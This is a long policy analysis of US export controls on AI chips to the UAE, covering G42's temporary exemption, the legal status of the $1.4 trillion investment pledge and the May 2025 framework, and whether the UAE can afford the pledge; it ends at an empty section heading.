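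Listed companies must still obey separate American restrictions on how buyers use the chips. BIS added one in November 2026 that requires exporters anywhere to get a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Significant" means above a set threshold, which can apply to several linked data centers together. BIS stated in July that being on the UAE list does not override such restrictions, so the new one should also apply to G42 and Microsoft in the UAE.

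The November rule also shows that Lutnick's department does not control chip policy alone, and it may never have. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

### G42's deadline

The exemption for G42 and Core42 runs for 270 days, to 6 April 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply like any unlisted company. If their application fails, exporters can still seek licenses for individual shipments to them.

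BIS did not define "U.S. companies". It described the eight American firms on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", but the discussions around G42 have been about its ownership. Within a week of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was to set up a new company in the United States, according to TNW. Bloomberg's sources said that G42 had made no final decision, and a company representative declined to discuss possible transactions. As of early December 2026, G42 had not announced a sale.

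Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat in April 2024, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake also holds a stake. Despite these American shareholders, BIS did not treat G42 as an American company.

This deadline is hard to explain if Washington mainly wanted Emirati money. A sale would send American capital to G42 or its current owners, while the $1.4 trillion pledge would send Emirati capital to the United States. BIS could have made G42's exemption depend on new investment in American data centers, but it asked G42 to come under an American parent company instead. That parent would have to answer to American regulators and courts, which would help address the fear that China might get access to the chips but would not fund data centers in the United States.

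American ownership appeals to G42 because it would be permanent. TNW argues that each of G42's earlier concessions secured only temporary permission, and that American ownership is the only arrangement it would not have to renew. That may be too strong, because BIS could approve a new application without an end date. But no operator can comfortably plan a multi-gigawatt campus around permission that expires in nine months.

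The short exemption also leaves BIS with some of the bargaining power over G42 that it gave up over the American companies. If G42 remains Emirati, the Commerce Secretary can in spring 2027 ask for better security, more investment or both.

Congress could change the terms before then. In November 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged colleagues to pass several bills tightening control of AI chips, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, wanted export controls in the annual defense policy bill. Hancock reports that Gulf governments are more immediately worried that Washington will become slower to approve chips.

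### Other explanations for the timing

The war with Iran explains the date of the July 2026 rule better than investment does. The UAE had promised the $1.4 trillion sixteen months earlier, and the United States had named it a Major Defense Partner in 2024, but the war was new. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after it began.

The war also explains the rule's breadth. BIS eased the Emirati government's access to military goods and some satellites, which have little to do with a bargain over data centers. It also moved the UAE into a group made up largely of NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain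 military items* (2026).

However, helping in the war was not enough. Israel carried out the strikes with the United States but is not in the group. Neither is Saudi Arabia, which has its own AI partnership with Washington. The war also began in February 2026, so it cannot explain anything BIS approved in 2025.

Security assurances explain the order in which buyers got their chips. BIS left G42, an Emirati company, out of the first batch, approved a limited number of chips for it the next month, and later gave it a temporary exemption. If Emirati investment had been the main test, G42 should have been among the first buyers approved.

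American officials had reasons to be careful with G42. It had worked closely with the Chinese technology company Huawei, and removed Huawei's equipment as part of its 2024 deal with Microsoft. That deal also let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology. Even so, some officials thought the May 2025 framework lacked detailed security conditions. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. G42, which has an interest in being seen as compliant, also credited the July exemption to compliance work by the company and the UAE, and to "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations".

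Security is a less convincing reason for Microsoft's wait in 2025. The company was already running Nvidia chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, so American officials knew the buyer and the place. Lutnick's reported demand for investment explains more about this delay than about any other part of the story, though officials may also have wanted tighter safeguards for newer chips.

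Competition with Huawei helps explain why the Trump administration wanted to sell so many chips. Sacks argued that Biden's restrictions had pushed Gulf countries "into China's arms". But in 2025 Huawei was offering potential Emirati customers only a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model, and remote access to better systems in China. By July it had won little business. Sacks and others saw this as a reason to hurry, while some of their colleagues saw it as proof that Huawei could do little. Fear of Huawei would have been a reason to issue licenses in the summer of 2025, so it makes the delay harder to explain.

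American companies also wanted the sales. Their influence could explain why eight of them received exemptions without an end date while G42 did not, although officials worried about security might have favored them simply because they were American. Huang seems to have mattered personally. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom Hancock interviewed during Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November 2026, called him "the main driver" of the company's relationship with the Gulf. Complaints from Huang and others may have helped end the 2025 delay, but the companies had wanted chips in the UAE since at least May, and no published account connects a particular approval to their lobbying.

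Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* raises the possibility that the chip approvals were among the favors that followed when a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business in January 2025. Helberg has rejected that implication, saying the United States wanted to export the chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

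## Was any of it legally binding?

Parts of it were. US export rules bind everyone who ships advanced chips to the UAE, and commercial contracts bind the companies that signed them. Nothing public suggests that the $1.4 trillion pledge creates a legal duty. The May 2025 framework is probably also a political commitment, but its status is harder to determine because neither government has published a signed text.

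### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

Two of the three main ways the United States makes promises to other governments are treaties and executive agreements, and both bind it under international law. A treaty, as the US Constitution uses the word, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The president makes an executive agreement without that vote, on authority that can come from an earlier treaty, an act of Congress or the Constitution itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The vast majority of binding agreements are now executive agreements, according to Anderson's *Why We’re Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (2026).

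A political commitment creates no duty under international law, though a government that breaks one can lose goodwill or provoke retaliation. American officials call a written promise of this kind a non-binding instrument. These are easier to make than binding agreements. A federal agency must consult the State Department before it signs a binding agreement but needs no authorization for a non-binding one, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

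In practice, the difference between a binding and a non-binding agreement can be small. Even when an agreement is binding, there is rarely a court that can order a government to pay, unless both sides accepted its jurisdiction in advance. Binding status mainly gives the injured side a legal ground for complaint and makes the promise harder for a new president to drop quietly. That could matter because the $1.4 trillion pledge runs until 2035, six years after Trump's term ends.

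### The pledge

No contract or memorandum underlying the White House's press release has become public. A binding promise would need to specify who must invest, how much and by when, but the release did not assign a share to any fund.

The UAE's own wording is no firmer. Its embassy writes that the country "has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States", and "partnership" could cover almost anything. If the UAE invests half that sum by 2035, the United States has no known legal way to claim the rest.

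Unlike the pledge itself, individual deals made under it can be legally binding. When an Emirati fund signs a contract to buy an American company, the seller can enforce the contract. But the US government is not normally a party to the contract, and the fund owes the seller nothing beyond that one purchase.

### The framework's missing text

The two governments have published little about the framework. The statement from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which the US Commerce Department also issued, is four paragraphs long. In it, the governments promise a working group "within 30 days of the agreement", which implies that an agreement exists apart from the statement, though not necessarily in writing.

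The statement's wording doesn't settle whether the framework is binding. "Agreed" and "joint commitments" sound legally binding, but a promise to "facilitate" cooperation is too vague to enforce. The statement also doesn't specify its legal status. By contrast, the trade terms that the United States and Britain published a week earlier state that the document "does not constitute a legally binding agreement", as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *What to Expect When You're Expecting a Trade Deal* (2025) points out.

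The statement's vague verbs and the lack of any published means of settling disputes suggest a political commitment rather than a legal one. The governments' handling of its only deadline suggests the same. The working group was due by mid-June 2025, but it first met on 26 March 2026, according to Geo News' *US, UAE deepen AI partnership despite regional tensions*. The governments may have set the group up on time and left it idle, but neither complained publicly about the nine-month gap.

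American law should have produced a clearer answer. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the binding agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. Since September 2023 it has also covered "qualifying" non-binding instruments, which are those that could have a significant effect on US foreign policy. State Department regulations list the factors to consider, including the instrument's importance to relations with the other country and the interest of Congress and the public. A written framework that two presidents presented together in Abu Dhabi would almost certainly qualify, so the State Department should have reported it whether or not it was binding.

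The Act and its regulations also give the agency that concludes an agreement 15 days to send it to the State Department, which reports to Congress the following month and must publish most texts within 120 days of their taking effect. If the framework took effect when the governments signed it on 15 May 2025, the department should have sent it to Congress by the end of June and published it by 12 September.

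There is no public sign that either happened. The State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) lists twelve non-binding instruments that the department reported to Congress on 30 January 2026, none of them for the UAE. That proves little, because most entries date from December 2025, and the framework would have been on the list only if the department had reported it very late.

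A letter from August 2026 is better evidence. Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to provide by 2 September the text of any agreements or memoranda with the UAE on export controls or the diversion of technology (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is one of the committees that the State Department must send these texts to. He had probably not received any such text, although members of Congress sometimes ask for documents they already have to get an answer on the record.

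Meeks may have written to the wrong department. Under the Act, a non-binding instrument also becomes reportable when the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it, but a letter to the Commerce Secretary does not have that effect. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this provision in April 2025 to get the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the text in its next monthly report.

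There could also be a lawful reason for the silence. The Act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, though that exemption seems unlikely to cover a framework the Commerce Department announced. The State Department can put sensitive material in a classified annex, and it does not have to publish classified agreements. Much of the framework may also never have been written down. The Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service found no similar explicit requirement for non-binding ones.

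The State Department has often failed to report or publish agreements on time, so the missing text need not mean that officials took special care to hide it. GAO found that the department reported nearly a third of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. Anderson, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, writes that the department stopped posting agreements in July 2025, when it laid off many employees, and had resumed only sporadically by March 2026. Lawfare sued that month, and on 31 August a federal judge rejected almost all of the government's motion to dismiss. Nixon (2026) reports in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that the complaint mentions undisclosed "economic and defense partnerships in the Middle East".

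Under the State Department's regulations in the eCFR, failing to follow the reporting rules does not affect an agreement's legal validity. Congress has twice cut off money for unreported agreements, but Nixon notes that both restrictions ended as soon as the administration handed over the text.

Some American politicians would see an advantage in non-binding terms. Moolenaar, writing for the House China Select Committee, told Lutnick in June 2025 that any such deal must "preserve U.S. flexibility to revise terms as threats evolve". A political commitment preserves that flexibility, but it gives the UAE the same freedom to revise its side.

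### Contracts between companies

The firmest written promises from the Emirati side are about security. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, negotiated with input from both governments. Chavez describes it as binding. It provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance. The companies have not released the text.

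The contract appears to cover only the parts of G42's data centers where Microsoft runs the cloud. According to Chavez, G42 removed Huawei equipment voluntarily, not under the contract. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement. G42 later offered to build a monitoring system for American officials, but Jacob Helberg of the State Department called it "a voluntary framework", so it is not a legally binding substitute.

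The known terms of the Microsoft contract do not require anyone to invest in American data centers. Even if another company's contract with G42 included such a requirement, that company would have to decide whether to enforce it against a business partner.

### What Japan put in writing

Japan's investment pledge shows how much more the UAE and US governments could have specified. Like the UAE's, it began as a large number, and what it covered was disputed. In the summer of 2025, Japan's cabinet described $550 billion as a ceiling on capital, loans and loan guarantees from government-affiliated institutions. Washington described it differently, as Reason (2025) reported, and Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations called the pledge "vaporware".

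The United States and Japan then signed a memorandum on 4 September 2025 that settled, for Japan, many of the points still open for the UAE. It requires the investments to be made by 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term. The president picks the projects on the advice of a committee chaired by the Commerce Secretary. After he picks one, Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money. If Japan declines, the United States can raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The United States had cut Japan's tariff rate to 15%, and it issued an order implementing the wider trade agreement on the day of the memorandum, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* (2026).

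No terms comparable to Japan's are public for the UAE. With terms like Japan's, an outsider could look up when a project's money was due and check whether it had arrived. No published document gives due dates for the UAE's payments, so nobody outside the two governments can tell if one is late.

Japan's terms depended on the threat of tariffs, which proved to be a weakness. Many of the administration's tariffs rested on a law about economic emergencies, and in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law does not authorize tariffs. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Supreme Court Tariff Decision & Second Term U.S. Trade Deals* concludes that the ruling took away one of the main tools behind the administration's trade deals. *Trump Says Countries Will Keep Deals Despite Tariff Ruling* (Moroses, 2026) reports that Trump said in February that countries would honor their deals anyway, though it was unclear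 how he would reimpose the tariffs.

The ruling did not affect export controls, which are based on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Washington can therefore still use them to pressure the UAE, even though the UAE's written obligations are much less extensive than Japan's.

### Chips as a means of enforcement

The framework did not release any chips by itself. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), BIS issued new guidance the week Trump visited the Gulf, and a Commerce Department official said that deals there still needed the department's approval. The department could refuse a license, delay a decision, or approve the license with conditions. An exporter that ignores a license condition breaks American law, whether or not the framework is binding.

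In the July 2026 rule, BIS gave up much of that control over the main buyers, and the rule's operative text does not make chip exports conditional on investment. BIS wrote in its Federal Register explanation that the UAE would get chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but gave no test for whether the buildout had been compromised. Microsoft could still lawfully send chips to its data centers in the UAE if Emirati funds stopped investing in the United States.

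However, BIS can quickly withdraw what it granted. The Export Control Reform Act lets it issue such rules without the usual published proposal, comment period or delay before they take effect, so it could remove a company from the list immediately. For G42, BIS could simply let the exemption lapse in April 2027.

Using this power to punish the UAE for slow investment could leave Microsoft or OpenAI with half-empty buildings in Abu Dhabi, because most of the listed companies are American. Chavez warns that revoking licenses can do political and financial damage. The US government also can't easily recover chips that have already arrived, but it can cut off the next generation. That is a serious threat to a country that wants to host the strongest models, because data centers need new chips every few years to keep up.

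The UAE can put pressure on Washington mainly by slowing its spending. Its funds can turn down American deals one at a time on ordinary commercial grounds, and the pledge has no yearly target that would reveal the slowdown. But a slowdown could also hurt the UAE, which wants things from Washington besides chips, including easier security reviews of its investments.

The timing favors the UAE because the chips were due to start arriving in 2025, while the pledge gives the UAE a decade to invest. An American official who wants to see investment first has to slow the chip deliveries, as Lutnick reportedly did in 2025.

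### Is it legal to trade licenses for investment?

If Lutnick did hold up licenses until the UAE invested, two legal prohibitions might apply. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4815) bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export license application. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state.

The debate over both has centered on China. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% to sell certain AI chips there, and Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025) reported that six Democratic senators asked for a reversal. The administration later announced that it would take 25% of the revenue from sales of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo, House members called that "likely illegal" because of the ban on license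 fees. But The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal* noted that it is unclear whether the August deal would count as a formal fee or tax, or whether anyone would challenge it.

The UAE arrangement is easier to defend than either payment. A fee or tax goes to the government, whereas an Emirati fund that buys into a data center in Texas owns part of it and keeps the returns. The license applicant is also usually an American company such as Nvidia or Microsoft, not the investor. And the Act lets BIS consider foreign policy as well as national security. Officials could argue that more computing capacity in the United States serves both, especially when they are allowing a large amount to be built abroad.

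Critics could reply that the effect matters more than the name. Under the dollar-for-dollar rule, the required investment rises with the value of the chips, as an export duty would. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and so was a tax, not a fee for using the port. But that charge went to the government, so the case only partly supports the critics. Their argument would also depend on what the condition cost the UAE. A fund that overpaid for an asset to get a license approved would in effect have paid for the license, but it would have lost nothing if it bought an asset it wanted anyway.

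The government's purpose is harder to defend. If BIS staff had concluded that a shipment was safe and Lutnick still held it back until investment money moved, he would have been using a security power to obtain an economic benefit. If the staff had concluded that the shipment was unsafe, investment in Texas would not have made it safer. The House members similarly argued that the H200 payment gives the government a reason to approve more chips than national security would justify. An official who wants to announce new data centers has the same incentive. The government's best answer is that "foreign policy" is a broad term, and that countries have long traded access to technology for other things.

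The arrangement would probably survive both the fee ban and the export tax ban, because no money goes to the government. The objection about purpose is stronger, but a court may never rule on it. The chip companies want their licenses and have little reason to sue the department that grants them. The Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies in court, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim.

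A written condition would be easier to challenge in court. The draft worldwide chip rule of March 2026 might have included one, and a company that lost a sale because of it could have cited the text in a lawsuit. In the UAE's case, a challenger would first have to prove that a condition existed, with little evidence beyond what unnamed officials told reporters.

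## Could the UAE afford $1.4 trillion?

Nothing public obliges the UAE to invest the full $1.4 trillion, so the total will depend on what the country can afford and what it wants to buy. Its income can't cover that much new investment in the United States. But its wealth is far larger than its income, and it could still reach the figure with borrowed money, outside partners and a generous definition of what counts toward the total.

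### Ten years at $140 billion

Spread evenly over ten years, the pledge comes to $140 billion a year. In *UAE's $1.4trn US pledge is political positioning, experts say*, Hamill-Stewart (2025) compared this with the UAE's gross domestic product (GDP) of $514 billion, of which it would take 27%. Economic growth since then has lowered that share only slightly. Gulf House put the assets of Emirati sovereign funds in May 2026 at $2.695 trillion, or 489% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $551 billion. The pledge would take 25% of that GDP each year.

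The current account surplus is a better test than GDP, most of which goes on wages, consumption and investment at home. The surplus is roughly what a country earns abroad, from exports and investments, minus what it pays to foreigners. Apart from changes in the value of what it already owns, a country can add to its net foreign wealth only by running a surplus. Hasnain Malik of the research firm Tellimer told Fast Company Middle East that each year's share of the pledge was three times the UAE's annual surplus, using IMF estimates for 2025. That implies a surplus of about $47 billion a year. If the UAE sent all of it to the United States for ten years, it would invest $470 billion, a third of the pledge, and would have no new money for other countries, such as Egypt, where ADQ alone has a $35 billion project on the Mediterranean coast.

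Direct investment on this scale is even harder to imagine. The White House put the UAE's stock of direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. To meet the pledge through direct investment alone, the UAE would have to add four times that amount every year. *Top US trading partners pledged to invest $5 trillion in America*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, put direct investment in the United States from all countries at $151 billion in 2024. Most of the $1.4 trillion would therefore have to be portfolio investment. Hamill-Stewart reported that portfolio holdings already make up about 72% of Emirati funds' overseas investment.

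The funds' recent pace of investment also falls short of what the pledge would need. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, counted just over $110 billion of investment worldwide in 2024 by the five most active Gulf funds, two of which belong to Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Such a low total probably excludes routine trading in listed shares and bonds, so it mainly shows that the funds make fewer large deals than the pledge would require.

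Neil Quilliam of the London think tank Chatham House told Hamill-Stewart that investing $140 billion a year was "not viable". He thought the exact number mattered less than the signal that the UAE preferred the United States to China, Russia and India as a partner. The energy newsletter MEES called investment on that scale "unlikely to ever be realized", though it still expected the UAE to invest heavily.

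### The wealth behind the pledge

A country can also invest by moving money it already has. Gulf House compiled these estimates of Emirati public wealth for May 2026:

| Investor | Assets | $1.4 trillion as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| ADIA | $1.128 trillion | 124% |
| Mubadala | $385 billion | 364% |
| ADQ, now part of L'Imad | $263 billion | 532% |
| All Abu Dhabi sovereign funds | $1.877 trillion | 75% |
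| All Emirati sovereign funds | $2.695 trillion | 52% |
| All Emirati public investors | $3.083 trillion | 45% |

The bottom row makes the pledge look easiest to afford, but it includes $274 billion of central bank reserves and $113 billion in social security funds, which have other purposes. Another $509 billion belongs to Dubai's funds. Abu Dhabi's $1.877 trillion is the more realistic base, since nearly all the investors named when the pledge was announced were from Abu Dhabi. The totals are also rough. The funds Gulf House lists individually add up to about $2.4 trillion, some $300 billion less than its total for all Emirati sovereign funds.

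Much of Abu Dhabi's money is already in the United States. ADIA had just over half of its holdings there in 2025, according to Hamill-Stewart, and Mubadala has $170 billion there. If that share has not changed, ADIA owns about $550 billion of assets elsewhere, and Mubadala owns about $215 billion. If the two funds sold everything they own outside the United States, including Mubadala's companies in Abu Dhabi, they would raise about $765 billion, or 55% of the pledge.

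Gregory Auclair and Adnan Mazarei of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, also doubted the Gulf pledges in a January 2026 study. According to the Daily Herald, they found that Saudi Arabia could meet its targets "with some difficulty", but that it would be harder for the UAE and Qatar, which might have to borrow.

The UAE's promise is larger than Saudi Arabia's relative to income, but the UAE has much more wealth to draw on. Saudi Arabia's original promise of $600 billion over four years came to 14% of its GDP a year, against a quarter or more for the UAE. Gulf House puts sovereign fund assets at 73% of GDP for Saudi Arabia and 489% for the UAE. Saudi Arabia has since raised its promise to $1 trillion. Tim Callen, a visiting fellow at the research institute AGSI, writes in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*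 that the country would have to sell assets or borrow to pay for its promise because it runs deficits. He told DW in 2025 that the UAE would earn current account surpluses even at the low oil prices of the time.

### Ways to reach the figure

Some analysts were more hopeful. Mohammed Soliman, then at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hamill-Stewart that the pledge was "ambitious yet viable" if private investors added to the public funds.

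Returns on existing investments could cover much of the pledge. At a forum in New York in November 2026, the UAE highlighted $1 trillion of investments in the United States (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*). If $1 trillion earns 7% a year and the owners reinvest all returns, it gains $967 billion in ten years, or 69% of the pledge, with no new cash from the UAE. At 9.2% a year, the gain would cover the whole $1.4 trillion.

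The looser reading of the White House announcement, in which Emirati holdings rise *to* $1.4 trillion, would be easier still. Holdings of $1 trillion earning 7% a year would reach that total in five years without the UAE adding any money.

However, the starting figure may be much too high. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics* put Emirati holdings at about $321 billion of mostly portfolio assets, plus the $35 billion of direct investment. At 7%, that $356 billion would gain only $344 billion in a decade. The true starting figure is probably between the two, because US statistics attribute assets held through places like the Cayman Islands or Luxembourg to those places. ADIA's roughly $500 billion and Mubadala's $170 billion alone total about $670 billion.

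The rate of return could also be lower than expected. Gulf House calculates that one of Dubai's large state holding companies made a profit equal to 4.6% of its assets in 2024. At that rate, $1 trillion would gain $568 billion in ten years. Emirates also use profits from their funds to pay for their budgets, which leaves less to reinvest.

A more basic objection to counting returns is that when the price of a fund's existing American shares rises, the fund gets richer but nobody in the United States receives any money. A dividend that the fund uses to buy something new is closer to what most people mean by investment, although that money originally came from an American company.

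Abu Dhabi could also invest the returns on its other assets in the United States. Its $1.877 trillion would grow by $1.4 trillion in ten years if it earned 5.7% a year. If the funds put all of that growth into American assets, they could meet the pledge without shrinking their holdings elsewhere. The American share of their wealth would rise from a little over a third to nearly two-thirds, counting only the known holdings of ADIA and Mubadala. A fund that wants to diversify would have good reason to stop well below that share.

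Borrowing could fill part of the gap. An IMF team that visited in July 2026 said that the UAE's low public debt left it ample room to borrow or spend more. But if the UAE put its whole $47 billion surplus into the United States each year and borrowed the other $93 billion, after ten years it would owe an extra $930 billion, or about 170% of its present GDP. Few governments would take on that much debt to buy foreign assets, which would have to earn at least as much as the interest to avoid a loss.

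### Gross, net and mobilized money

The easiest way to reach $1.4 trillion is to choose a favorable way of counting. The total could be gross purchases, which include everything Emirati investors buy in the United States, with no deduction for what they sell. It could be net new money, which is purchases minus sales and so excludes money already in the country. Or it could be capital "mobilized", which is the full cost of the projects Emirati investors take part in, including the shares paid by partners and lenders.

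| Measure | What the UAE would need each year | Could it afford this? |
|---|---|---|
| Gross purchases | $140 billion of purchases, which ADIA could make by replacing 28% of its American holdings | Yes, easily |
| Net new money | $140 billion from outside the United States, three times the UAE's surplus | Only with huge asset sales or borrowing |
| Capital mobilized | $35 billion, if Emirati investors pay a quarter of each project's cost | Yes, if it can find enough projects |

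Steptoe's *The Economic Risks Behind the United States' $10 Trillion Investment Deals* illustrates the difference between gross and net investment with a sovereign fund that sells US Treasury bonds it already owns and puts the proceeds into an American project. Gross investment would rise by the full price of the project, but the country would not receive an equal amount of new capital. The project could still be useful, for example by adding a power plant. Steptoe also notes that when American banks lend to these projects, less of the money is foreign.

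Gulf House reports that ADQ and Energy Capital Partners are each funding half of their $25 billion venture. Because the total includes partners' money, the venture counts as $25 billion of mobilized capital, but at most $12.5 billion of that is Emirati.

Neither government has published which measure it uses. EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UAE's ambassador said the plan was ahead of its first-year targets, but did not disclose the targets or an itemized total. The White House originally promised an increase in Emirati investments. That wording fits net money best, because gross purchases can reach any level without an increase in investments.

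American officials have also counted investment loosely in other cases. Steptoe found that, of the $9.49 trillion of investment that the Commerce Department credits to the administration, at most $4.12 trillion involved language about investing in the United States. Only $217.7 billion was new spending with an explicit or official link to named projects. The Cato Institute's *Trump's $18 Trillion Fantasy* cites a Bloomberg analysis that was more favorable to the White House's similar list but still found that about $2.6 trillion of it wasn't investment.

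Even on a generous estimate of the UAE's funds, a shortage of projects could limit its investment. Steptoe's comparisons imply that foreigners spent only about $14 billion in 2025 on greenfield investment, meaning new factories and other new facilities. Spending $140 billion a year that way would take about ten times as much land, electricity and skilled labor as all foreign investors used that year. Buying existing companies and shares would avoid this problem.

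### What the Iran war changed

The war that began in February 2026 hit the UAE harder than its neighbors. By Gulf House's count, Iran fired 521 ballistic missiles and 2,141 drones at Emirati targets, roughly as many as at all the other Gulf Cooperation Council members combined. The UAE had to spend more on defense and repairs while earning less from tourism.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, also cut the UAE's oil exports. Gulf House reports that the UAE had been shipping about 3.5 million barrels a day through the strait. The UAE switched to a pipeline to Fujairah, on the coast outside the strait, but the pipeline carries at most 1.8 million barrels a day. At that volume, oil would have to sell for nearly twice its earlier price to bring in the same revenue.

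Oil prices rose a lot, which protected the UAE's finances better than its economy. Before the war, the IMF expected the economy to grow by 5% in 2026, EnterpriseAM reported. By November it expected 0.2%, according to TradeArabia's *UAE real GDP growth projected at 0.2% in 2026, says IMF* (2026). But the IMF team in July expected both the government budget and the external balance to stay in surplus, partly because of higher oil prices, TradeArabia reported.

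Forecasters expect a quick recovery. The IMF projects growth of 7.3% in 2027, according to Rahman (2026), in *IMF puts UAE back into growth territory for 2026*. The World Bank was more pessimistic about 2026, forecasting a 1.6% contraction, but more optimistic about 2027, forecasting 9.5% growth, according to Gokulan, in *UAE economy poised for 'counterattack' with 9.5% growth forecast in 2027*. Both forecasts put the economy about 8% larger in 2027 than in 2025. They could still prove wrong, since ships in the strait remained at risk. TradeArabia reported an attack on an ADNOC vessel there in November.

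The war also showed that a wealthy government may still want a ready source of dollars. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE's central bank governor had raised with American officials the idea of a currency swap line, which would let the central bank exchange its own currency for dollars. Trump confirmed that the administration was considering it. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba denied any shortage of dollars and pointed to more than $2 trillion in sovereign assets and $300 billion in reserves, according to The National's *UAE economy highly resilient, ambassador to US says* (2026). Those assets make his denial plausible, but a fund can't quickly sell a port or a stake in a private company. Putting more money into American data centers and power plants would leave the funds with more assets that are hard to sell in a crisis.

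Emirati investors sold about $15 billion of American financial assets in the first months of the war, according to Callen's *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship*. That is a tiny share of what they own, and Callen expects the setback to be temporary. But he warns that Gulf governments may keep more of their capital at home after the war to rebuild infrastructure and find new trade routes. TRENDS MENA's *Gulf sovereign wealth funds face a strategic test amid escalating conflict* similarly considers a slowdown in foreign investment more likely than emergency sales.

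The UAE left OPEC, the oil exporters' group that limits its members' production, in May 2026 and wants to export 5 million barrels a day. Gulf House expects the sovereign funds to help pay for a larger Fujairah pipeline, and the same funds are supposed to finance most of the American pledge. If exports reach that level, the UAE will eventually have more to invest abroad than it had before the war. Until then, the pipeline, air defenses and repairs compete with American projects for money. If the UAE invested nothing in the United States in one of the pledge's ten years, it would have to invest an average of about $156 billion in each of the other nine.

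### Saudi Arabia's first pledge to Trump

Trump has said that Saudi Arabia agreed to buy $450 billion of American products during his first term. Callen checked this claim against trade and investment data in *Distinguishing Myth From Reality*. American exports of goods and services to Saudi Arabia totaled $92 billion from 2017 to 2020, which was 20% of the claimed sum and less than the $110 billion exported during President Obama's second term.

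Callen then tried a more generous count that included financial investments. Saudi holdings of American shares and bonds rose by about $130 billion over the period, which would bring the total to $222 billion, or 49% of the claim. Saudi Arabia's foreign assets as a whole rose by about $200 billion. Even if all of that had gone to the United States, the total would have stayed below $300 billion, or about 65%.

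The same percentages of $1.4 trillion would be $290 billion to $910 billion. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia mainly promised to buy products over a few years, while the UAE promised to invest over ten and has much larger funds. But the Saudi case shows how far a government can fall short of the total it announced, even by a generous count.

Companies seem to have kept their promises more often. Goldman Sachs found that investors eventually carried out about four-fifths of the commitments announced in Trump's first term, according to The Deep Dive's *Economists Question Trump's $10 Trillion Investment Claims*. The failures the article mentions are corporate, such as the Wisconsin factory where the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn cut its planned investment from $10 billion to $672 million. A company that has chosen a site and a product has usually done more planning than a government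 that announces a round total, so four-fifths is probably too high a guess for the UAE. Analysts cited in the article doubt that even companies will match that rate this time.

Saudi Arabia's shortfall did little visible harm to its standing with Trump. In January 2025 he said he would consider making his first foreign trip to the kingdom again if it bought another $500 billion of American products, and he went there that May after it promised $600 billion. The UAE has more to lose from a visible shortfall because G42's chip exemption expires in April 2027.

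## How much has the UAE invested since the pledge?

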